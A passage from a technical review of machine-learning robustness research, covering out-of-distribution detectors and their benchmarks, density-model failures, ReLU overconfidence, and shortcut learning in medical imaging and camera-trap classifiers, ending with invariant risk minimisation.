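| Top probability | 51.0 / 90.9 | 80.4 / 75.5 | None |
| ODIN | 35.7 / 91.1 | 74.6 / 77.4 | 1,000 images from each test collection, for T and ε |
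| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1 / 93.3 | 54.0 / 84.1 | Validation images from each test collection, for layer weights and ε |
| Energy score | 33.0 / 91.9 | 73.6 / 79.6 | None |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5 / 98.3 | 58.1 / 85.2 | Auxiliary images for training; validation outliers for λ |
| Energy with outlier training | 3.3 / 98.9 | 47.6 / 88.5 | Auxiliary images for training; validation outliers for the margins |

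On CIFAR-10, the energy score cut FPR95 by 18 points compared with the top probability but raised AUROC by only one point. On textures, its AUROC was lower than the top probability's (85.2% against 88.5%). Training on outliers brought much larger gains on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 even the best method accepted almost half of the test outliers. The test outliers came mostly from far-OOD datasets, so these results provide little evidence about near-OOD inputs.

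Some of these methods remained standard comparisons for years. For example, *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) used the top probability, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance as baselines for detecting new kinds of industrial fault.

### Ensembles

Several networks can reveal uncertainty that a single network conceals. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train M networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities:

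p̄(k | x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(k | x).

The top averaged probability can serve as a detection score, but the disagreement between the networks carries further information. Let H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k be the entropy of a prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. One measure of disagreement is

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m),

the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones. A high value means the input is less ID-like.

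Suppose three of five networks give a raccoon dog a 90% chance of being a badger and a 10% chance of being a fox, and the other two give the reverse. The average probability of badger is 58%. The average would be the same if all five networks gave a blurred animal a 58% chance of being a badger and a 42% chance of being a fox. But disagreement is 0.36 for the raccoon dog and 0 for the blurred animal. The networks agree about how ambiguous the blurred animal is, which makes it a known unknown in Dietterich's terms.

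Deep ensembles are based on the assumption that networks trained on the same data will agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, where larger ensembles made less confident predictions than single networks. An ensemble of M networks requires no outliers for training, but it takes about M times as much computation to train and run as one network.

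The assumption can fail because the networks share their training data and usually their design. If black and white stripes are enough to identify every badger in the reserve's photographs, all five networks may rely on stripes. They would then all classify a striped cushion left in the woods as a badger, and there would be almost no disagreement to mark the input as unusual.

### Evidence that detectors transfer to other outliers

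Researchers who tuned or trained detectors on outliers knew that users would rarely have examples of the outliers they would encounter. They therefore tested whether a detector tuned or trained on one kind of outlier could recognize other kinds.

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on each of seven out-of-distribution datasets in turn and tested each version on all seven. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet images was 7.5% for six of the seven tuning sets, including two of pure noise. Tuning on cropped scene images raised it to 14.9%, still far below the 40.7% obtained by using the classifier's top class probability as the score.

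ODIN's settings transferred less well in a Wide ResNet, another network design. On crops of scenes, FPR95 was 21.8% when the settings were tuned on the same collection and 31.3% when they were tuned on shrunken TinyImageNet photographs. Using the top probability alone gave 35.0%, so tuning on TinyImageNet lost more than two-thirds of ODIN's improvement. In 2018, the OD-test protocol required separate outliers for tuning and testing.

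Lee and colleagues replaced the outliers in their validation sets with adversarial images, ordinary images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Developers can make these images from in-distribution data alone. The results below are for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where the change reduced detection performance the most.

| FPR95 (%) by test outliers | Top probability | ODIN: tuned on test outliers / adversarial images | Mahalanobis: tuned on test outliers / adversarial images |
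|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.7 | 37.3 / 87.8 | 8.1 / 58.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 79.6 | 50.8 / 66.5 | 9.1 / 29.7 |
| LSUN scenes | 81.2 | 54.4 / 68.4 | 9.1 / 43.4 |

Elsewhere, the method's performance often dropped very little. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, for example, the same network's FPR95 on scenes rose from 1.1% to 1.9%. Lee and colleagues conclude that their method, tuned on adversarial images, outperforms even ODIN tuned on the test outliers. That is true in 15 of their 18 comparisons, but ODIN did better in the other three, all with SVHN as the outliers.

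*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* makes the strongest case for transfer, because its detectors never train on the collections used to test them. Training with photographs as outliers raised a house-number classifier's AUROC for detecting emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved from 79.9% to 99.8% on a type of random noise quite unlike any photograph.

The same experiments found that the variety of the auxiliary outliers mattered more than their number. When the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier came from ten classes of CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged 78.5%. Thirty classes raised it to 85.1%, and using more than fifty added almost nothing. Using 50,000 images from the larger auxiliary collection worked nearly as well as using all of it.

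Artificial outliers were less useful than real ones. A network trained with outliers made by adding noise to training images learned to recognise that noise but got no better at detecting anything else. Outliers from an image generator raised AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real ones raised it to 97.2%. Giving more weight to difficult outliers helped with the hardest test cases but made the detector slightly worse at rejecting noise.

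80 Million Tiny Images is so broad that it probably contains many scenes and textures, so good results on other photographs of scenes and textures are weak evidence that a detector can handle unanticipated kinds of input. The results on emojis and noise are better evidence, but both are far-OOD. Later results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that transfer depends on how well the auxiliary images cover the test outliers.

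A theorem in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) helps explain this dependence for energy with outlier training. It describes the best possible solution to the training problem, in which the energy score satisfies

−E(x) = q(x) × (m_out − m_in) − m_out,

where q(x) is the probability that x came from the in-distribution training data rather than the auxiliary outliers. The ideal detector therefore ranks inputs exactly as a classifier trained to separate those two collections would. If neither collection can produce an infrared frame, q(x) is undefined for that frame, and its score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

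## 2018–2021: Tests on outliers the detectors were not tuned for

The researchers who developed ODIN and outlier exposure chose the outliers they used to check whether their own detectors transferred. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, turned this check into a standard procedure, OD-test, and applied it to other researchers' methods. Its central rule is that a detector's settings must be fixed before it is run on any of the collection of outliers that will test it.

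### OD-test

Each run uses one source collection and two outlier collections:

1. The testers train whatever the method needs on source images. For a detector that uses the top probability, this is an ordinary classifier, and only the threshold remains to be set.
2. They choose the settings that best separate held-out source images from the first outlier collection.
3. They measure the detector's accuracy on new source images and on the second outlier collection. Both groups count equally, so guessing gives 50%.

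The testers repeat this for every permitted combination and average the results. The six sources were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL-10, whose classes are almost the same as CIFAR-10's. The outliers came from these six collections, a collection of letters and two kinds of random noise. Each source therefore has eight possible outlier collections, or seven for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 if they are never paired with each other. This gives 46 pairs for the usual test with a single outlier collection, and 308 triplets for OD-test.

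The simplest method was a network trained directly to distinguish source images from images in the first outlier collection. It separated those two groups almost perfectly, but averaged 68% accuracy on the second outlier collection. When set to accept nearly all source images, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

Shafaei and colleagues found that methods with more freedom to fit the first outliers generally lost the most accuracy when tested on others. A threshold is a single number, whereas a network has millions of parameters and can use any difference between two collections. If the reserve trained a network to separate visitors' photographs from indoor pictures, the network might learn to detect daylight, which would not help it recognise a raccoon dog.

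A threshold tuned on one kind of outlier can also work badly on another. Suppose ordinary photographs score about 0.9, and the staff tune the threshold on photographs of lorries, which score about 0.2. A threshold of 0.55 separates the two groups. If raccoon dogs score 0.7, the detector accepts all of them, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. AUROC would remain perfect because it ignores the threshold, so OD-test is the stricter measure here.

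ODIN did best on the larger and more realistic images, but its average accuracy stayed below 80%. On simple images such as handwritten digits, comparing an input's raw pixels with those of the nearest training images was enough. Averaged over all the experiments, this nearest-neighbour rule even beat the top-probability method and deep ensembles, although its accuracy on larger images was close to chance. More varied ordinary data also made detection harder. Most methods did much worse with CIFAR-100 as the source of ordinary data than with CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number of images and the same image size.

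The paper also concludes that more accurate classifiers did not make better detectors, which seems to conflict with the correlation that Vaze and colleagues later reported. The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the paper compares only two network designs and reports their accuracy on the training images. Except on TinyImageNet, the two designs' accuracies differ by less than 2 percentage points.

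OD-test's results have other limits. The largest images were 96 by 96 pixels, and half of all test inputs were outliers. The methods date from 2018 or earlier and don't include Mahalanobis distance or outlier exposure. The outlier datasets were also already familiar to researchers. ODIN's designers, for example, had used TinyImageNet and random noise. The 68% result shows the risk of training on one narrow set of outliers, and Shafaei and colleagues advise practitioners to use as wide a variety as they can.

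### Density models that prefer foreign images

One way to detect outliers is to flag inputs to which a density model assigns a low probability density p(x). This method needs neither labels nor example outliers, which makes it attractive for detecting unanticipated kinds of input. But the density model PixelCNN++ gave house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10 photographs in the outlier-exposure experiments, and it also did worse than guessing in some of OD-test's settings.

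Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that the problem affects several kinds of model. They concentrated on Glow, which uses an invertible function f to turn an image into simple random noise. The density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the last term records how much f stretches or shrinks space around x. They report −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, in bits per dimension. A lower number means a higher density.

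| Glow's training data | Its own test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house number therefore gets about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other kinds of model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, also gave higher densities to the house numbers. Averaging five Glow models did not correct this. The CIFAR-10 model gave its highest densities to images of a single colour. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs higher densities than house numbers.

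A simple example shows how a model can assign higher density to foreign images than to its training images. Suppose the pixel values in the training data are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ², and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. The foreign images have the same mean but a smaller variance, s². The average log density per value is C − s²/(2σ²) for foreign images and C − ½ for training images, where C is the same constant. Because s² < σ², the foreign images score higher.

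If s is 0.9σ, the difference is 0.095 per value, or about 292 for the whole image. Among ordinary images, the log density has a standard deviation of only about 39. Almost every foreign image therefore has a higher density than almost every ordinary one, and AUROC is close to 0. The density is highest at the centre, but because each image has 3,072 values, nearly all ordinary images lie about 55σ away from it.

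Nalisnick and colleagues derive a more general approximation for two collections with the same mean x₀:

average log p (foreign) − average log p (training) ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_foreign − Σ_training)].

Σ is a covariance matrix and ∇² log p is the curvature of the log density, which is negative around a peak. The expression is therefore positive when the out-of-distribution data vary less than the training data. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, but SVHN has less variance in all three colour channels. Making images greyer reduces their variance, and this raised the density the model assigned to them, as the formula predicts.

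Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is crude. They evaluate it only for a version of Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, where it predicts higher densities for SVHN regardless of the model's parameters.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that estimation error more plausibly explains the failures. If CIFAR-10's distribution never produces house numbers, they have zero density under it, and a correct model would reject them all.

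A tiny error can be enough to make a model trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. A Glow model trained on SVHN encodes house numbers at an average of 2.057 bits per dimension. Suppose this model is mixed with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, so that one generated image in a billion comes from the SVHN model. The mixture encodes CIFAR-10 photographs worse than the CIFAR-10 model does by less than two billionths of a bit per image. But it encodes house numbers at an average of at most about 2.07 bits per dimension, compared with 3.46 for CIFAR-10 photographs. Training could hardly correct such an error, because removing it would barely change the loss.

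The same mixture would also be the correct model if one photograph in a billion really did show a house number. A detector that flags low-density images would then fail even if its density estimate were perfect. Density measures how often the distribution produces one particular image, and there are vastly more possible photographs of animals and vehicles than of house numbers, so each animal or vehicle photograph gets a smaller share of the probability. Which explanation applies therefore depends on whether the house-number images lie inside the support of the training distribution, and a training set is not enough to determine this.

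### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a correction in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They noticed that a model trained on Fashion-MNIST gave higher densities to images with more black pixels (a correlation of 0.85). MNIST images are mostly black background, so the model gave them high densities regardless of what they showed.

Suppose an image consists of an independent background part and a semantic part. Its log density is then the sum of the two parts' log densities. Ren and colleagues train a second model on copies of the training data in which they replace randomly chosen pixels, typically 10–20% of them. This destroys most of the objects' structure but preserves general statistics such as the amount of black. The detection score is

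log p(x) − log p_background(x).

If both models treat the background equally well, its contribution cancels out and the score depends only on the semantic part.

They also tested the method on DNA, training on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and using 60 classes discovered after 2016 as test outliers. Here the confounding statistic was the share of the letters G and C in a sequence.

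| AUROC (%) | Density | Likelihood ratio | Outliers for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | 8.9 | 99.4 | Images of letters |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 9.5 | 93.0 | Grey copies of CIFAR-10 |
| Known against new bacteria | 62.6 | 75.5 | 60 classes discovered from 2011 to 2016 |

In every case, the outliers used to choose the settings differed from the test outliers. The DNA test is especially realistic because the classes treated as unknown were discovered after the known ones. It also produced by far the lowest score, even though the researchers had anticipated that the outliers would be new classes of bacteria.

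Later papers found that the likelihood-ratio correction can fail on other outliers. According to *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), it raised AUROC on MNIST from 16.5% to 86.4% for a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, compared with using plain density. But it lowered AUROC on house numbers from 99.8% to 54.6%.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) varied the brightness of the house numbers shown to CIFAR-10 models. When the background model's training images were altered one way, AUROC was 99.5% on very dark images and 31.2% on very bright ones. Altering them another way gave at least 88% at every brightness except the darkest. Both papers propose competing methods, and their versions of the likelihood ratio may differ from the original. Still, users of the method must decide which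 statistics count as background, and a choice that suits one kind of outlier can make another harder to detect.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a related weakness of classifiers follows from the structure of the networks. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant.

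A network has a finite number of units, so they can be on or off in only finitely many patterns. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, meaning the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx move outward along a ray. The ray cannot leave a convex region and come back, so it passes through finitely many regions and then stays in the last one. From there on, the logit of class k is αs_k + c_k, where s_k and c_k are constants. If class 1 has the largest slope s_1, its probability is

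1 / [1 + Σ_{k≠1} exp(−α(s_1 − s_k) + c_k − c_1)].

Every exponential shrinks towards 0 as α grows, so the probability approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which ensures that one class has the largest slope in almost every direction.

For example, if the logits of two classes at distance a are 2a and a, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which is 0.73 at a = 1, 0.993 at a = 5 and 0.99995 at a = 10. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1,000, as ODIN does, only delays the increase, so the score reaches 0.993 at a = 5,000. The largest logit and the energy score also grow without limit in this example.

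A radial basis function network does not behave like this. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), which measure similarity to the training examples x_i. When x is far from every training example, every logit is close to 0, so all classes get nearly the same probability.

The theorem does not apply directly to ordinary images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. It is therefore compatible with Vaze and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar photographs tend to produce smaller logits. The theorem is most relevant to inputs without fixed limits, such as readings from a faulty sensor.

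Hein and colleagues found a similar effect within the normal pixel range. They multiplied images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to that range. For ordinary networks trained on four image collections, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%.

They also tried training networks to have low confidence on noise images, using either the original images or versions altered to make the network as confident as possible. The table shows AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

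| Test outliers, AUROC (%) | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Altered noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| House numbers | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |

Training on plain noise did not protect the network against altered noise. Both versions of the training helped with house numbers, which neither had used, but neither helped with other photographs. The theorem still applies to the retrained networks, so Hein and colleagues could always make them overconfident by multiplying the pixel values of noise images by a large enough number.

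### Rankings that depend on the data

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested whether a user who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can safely choose the detector with the best published results. They trained the same network design in a standard way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and formed 16 pairs of training data and outliers. They fixed ODIN's settings in advance and left out its step of altering the input pixels, and they measured Mahalanobis distance only near the network's final layer, so neither method needed outliers for tuning.

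Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only three when Tajwar and colleagues used a tenth of the training data. They attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. For 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, while a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images.

| Training data and outliers, AUROC (%) | Top probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
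|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 as outliers | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 |
| The same, with a tenth of the training data | 77.8 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 as outliers | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN as outliers | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN as outliers, with a tenth of the training data | 60.5 | 55.5 | 89.7 |

Counting wins exaggerates some of the differences. On the six pairs with SVHN as the training data, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance were never more than 0.8 points apart. Other gaps are large and go in both directions. In the last row, Mahalanobis distance beats ODIN by 34 points, although ODIN usually does better with such a small training set.

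Ren and colleagues' results show a similar reversal between kinds of data. Mahalanobis distance was the best of the existing methods they tested on Fashion-MNIST, with an AUROC of 94.2%, but on DNA it scored 52.5%, little better than guessing.

Tajwar and colleagues constructed two small examples to explain why rankings change. In one, two training classes form clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers lie around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier is more confident about the outliers than about the training classes, because the outliers are farther from the boundary between the classes. Scoring inputs by the classifier's top probability gives an AUROC of 0%, while scoring them by distance to the nearest training point gives 100%. Hein and colleagues proved this effect for ReLU networks.

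In the other example, the outliers lie near the boundary between the two classes, close to a few unusual training points. The top probability then scores 100%, but distance to the nearest training point scores only 32.5%.

One distance score, the average squared distance to the members of the closest class, would work in both examples. Tajwar and colleagues report that it achieves 100% in the second. But it would fail if a class formed a ring of radius R and an outlier lay at its centre. The outlier's average squared distance to the class would be R², compared with 2R² for a typical member, so the outlier would appear more normal than the class's own members.

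Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the general problem of detecting any outlier is too broad, and that researchers should study narrower versions with more structure. Tuning ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on examples of the test outliers improved both methods but did not produce a consistent ranking. Mahalanobis distance then won on 11 of the 16 pairs with all the training data, but on only six with a tenth of it.

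### Separate outliers for tuning

Some later benchmarks adopted OD-test's separation between tuning and testing. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) include an "external" collection of outliers for training detectors or choosing their settings. They reject tuning on samples of the test outliers because users could not do this in practice.

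In the smaller benchmark, the classifier learns 40 classes of CIFAR-100, and the external outliers come from TinyImageNet. The other 60 CIFAR-100 classes serve as near-OOD test inputs, while scenes, house numbers, textures and noise serve as far-OOD ones. The larger benchmark uses 200 ImageNet classes for training, 394 others as external outliers and a further 200 as near-OOD test inputs.

Kim and colleagues argued that a detector should also flag inputs that the classifier gets wrong, even if they belong to a known class. Deep ensembles performed best on this combined task, whereas in OD-test they had done worse than comparing raw pixels. Each method worked well on only some kinds of unknown input. Methods good at finding the classifier's mistakes did poorly at detecting outliers, and popular outlier detectors could make mistakes harder to find.

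A separate tuning collection prevents developers from fitting their settings to the test outliers, which answers one criticism of the earlier tests. But it does not ensure that the test outliers are unexpected, because the same people choose both collections. In the ImageNet benchmark, the tuning outliers and the near-OOD test outliers come from the same source. Kim and colleagues' stated rule removes classes that overlap with the training classes, so the two groups of outliers may still resemble each other.

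Each of their benchmarks also has only one external collection. A detector may do well because that collection happens to suit the test outliers, and readers could not tell this from its score. OD-test, by contrast, tried every permitted combination, but the average of its 308 results does not show which tuning outliers prepared a detector for which test.

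## 2018–2022: Shortcut learning, or models that rely on cues which fail in use

The outliers in most detection tests come from new classes or other datasets. But a classifier can also fail on a known animal in an ordinary-looking photograph, if it learned to rely on something that merely appeared with the animal in training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, say that such a classifier has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions, such as those of real use.

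"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a small example. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on these pictures correctly classified new ones with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape would have worked equally well in training, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules give the right answer on every picture with that layout, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule a network has learned.

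### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. AUROC here measures how well a model separates X-rays that show pneumonia from those that don't.

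A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Measured separately at each hospital, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined figure can be higher than both because it includes pairs of patients from different hospitals, and the network can rank many of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

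A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also revealed the hospital.

To check whether pneumonia networks use this information, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied the percentage at each hospital. The second column of the table gives the AUROC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated from these percentages.

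| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on held-out X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but its performance on X-rays from Indiana did not improve. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Networks trained on a single hospital's data also showed no significant drop in performance on the Indiana X-rays.

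The problem remains even when a network is trained and tested at one hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

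### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources perfectly predicted the disease in the training data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Its networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

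Simpler models lost as much performance. The gap also remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in what the labels meant did not explain the gap.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. X-rays carry a letter or token that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image (multiplying the odds by about a million) and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy, because it shows that changing a specific cue changes the prediction. However, the published figures come from a single pair of images.

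Even when the positive and negative X-rays both came from the Valencia area, networks trained on them also did well on their own test images and poorly on the first dataset. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a CT scan classifier whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues found that contrast and sharpness alone can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays.

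Testing a model at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a cue and still pass the external test. Zech and colleagues give the similar example of a network that relies on the chest tubes used to treat a collapsed lung, which may work at every hospital yet miss untreated patients.

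### Animals at new camera sites

The closest real counterpart to the reserve is *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Beery, Van Horn and Perona. They used 57,868 photographs of 15 classes of animal, taken by 20 automatic cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on photographs taken at ten sites on even days, then tested it on photographs from the same sites on odd days and from nine new sites.

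| Classification error | Same sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Photographs cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so label shift probably does not explain the gap. More data of the same kind did not close the gap either. Quadrupling the number of cropped training images per site raised accuracy at new sites by less than three percentage points. Beery and colleagues estimate that reaching the same error rate at new sites takes 20 times as many training examples of a class. They also tried a version of domain-adversarial training, but it did not help.

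Cropping removed most of the background and halved the gap in percentage points, which suggests that the network had been using the background. But the error rate still more than doubled at new sites. Crops keep some background, and lighting and camera angle also differ between sites. Unlike DeGrave and colleagues' experiment with edited X-rays, this one does not isolate a particular shortcut.

The network's confidence scores also did not reliably reveal its errors. At one new site, it labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon" with 0.84 confidence.

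### Why training settles on shortcuts

Sometimes a shortcut improves the test score. When a third of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia and only about 1% of another's do, the best possible classifier for that mixture uses the hospital as a cue. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because the goal of training conflicts with what users want.

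In the star-and-moon example there is no such conflict, since shape would have scored just as well as location. The network learns whichever rule is easier for it to learn, which Geirhos and colleagues say depends on its design, its training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. The usual classification loss does little to push a network beyond a simple predictor once it has found one, and gradient descent tends to find simple functions. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, would have been less able to use location. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) likewise describes networks as tending to learn easy features rather than those that make up the object.

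An easy feature can dominate a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier has to tell badgers from foxes using two features, background and shape. Every badger has the values (5, 1) and every fox has (−5, −1). Either feature alone would separate them, but the background varies more. If the classifier is a logistic regression whose weights start at zero, every training step changes the background and shape weights in the ratio 5:1, so they stay in that ratio. The background therefore contributes 5 × 5 = 25 times as much to the logit as the shape does.

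The classifier makes no errors on test photographs of this kind. If a badger walks in front of a fox's usual background, the contributions are −25 and +1, and the classifier labels the photograph "fox". More training photographs of the same kind would not change the ratio. Deep networks are more complex, but Geirhos and colleagues also report that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts.

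### Models that tie on the test set

An underspecified training procedure can return many different models that do equally well on the test set. To measure the consequences, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
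|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which copies would do best on the altered images. On ObjectNet, their average accuracies were close, but any two copies disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same classes.

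D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a BERT model to judge how similar two sentences are, and the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. They also measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. How strongly a model relied on gender stereotypes therefore depended partly on the random seed used in training.

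However, all the copies shared most of the accuracy loss under stress. A network two standard deviations above average would still classify only about 25% of the pixelated images correctly, so choosing a better seed would recover little of that loss. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only a few of the models that would score equally well on the test set, so their results are conservative.

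Deep ensembles give no warning when all their networks rely on the same cue. This is more likely with structural failures, where a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, as it did in the mixed hospital data, than with underspecification, where different rules fit the training data equally well.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The most discussed remedy of the period assumes that developers have training data from several environments, such as hospitals or camera sites. A shortcut's relation to the label tends to vary between environments, whereas a badger's shape should indicate "badger" in all of them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this into a training objective. Let Φ be the network that computes the features, w the classifier that uses them, and R_e the average loss in environment e. The method chooses Φ and w to

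minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must also be the best possible classifier on Φ in each environment taken separately.

Domain-adversarial training, by contrast, makes the features equally common in each domain without checking that they mean the same thing.

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated the idea on handwritten digits with two labels, one for 0–4 and one for 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels and coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label for 90% of the digits in one training environment and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. A model that uses colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test, while one that uses shape is right 75% of the time in both. Colour breaks the condition on w because the probability that a red digit has the label matching its colour is 90% in one training environment and 80% in the other.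 Ordinary training reached 17% accuracy on the test environment, and the new method reached 67%.

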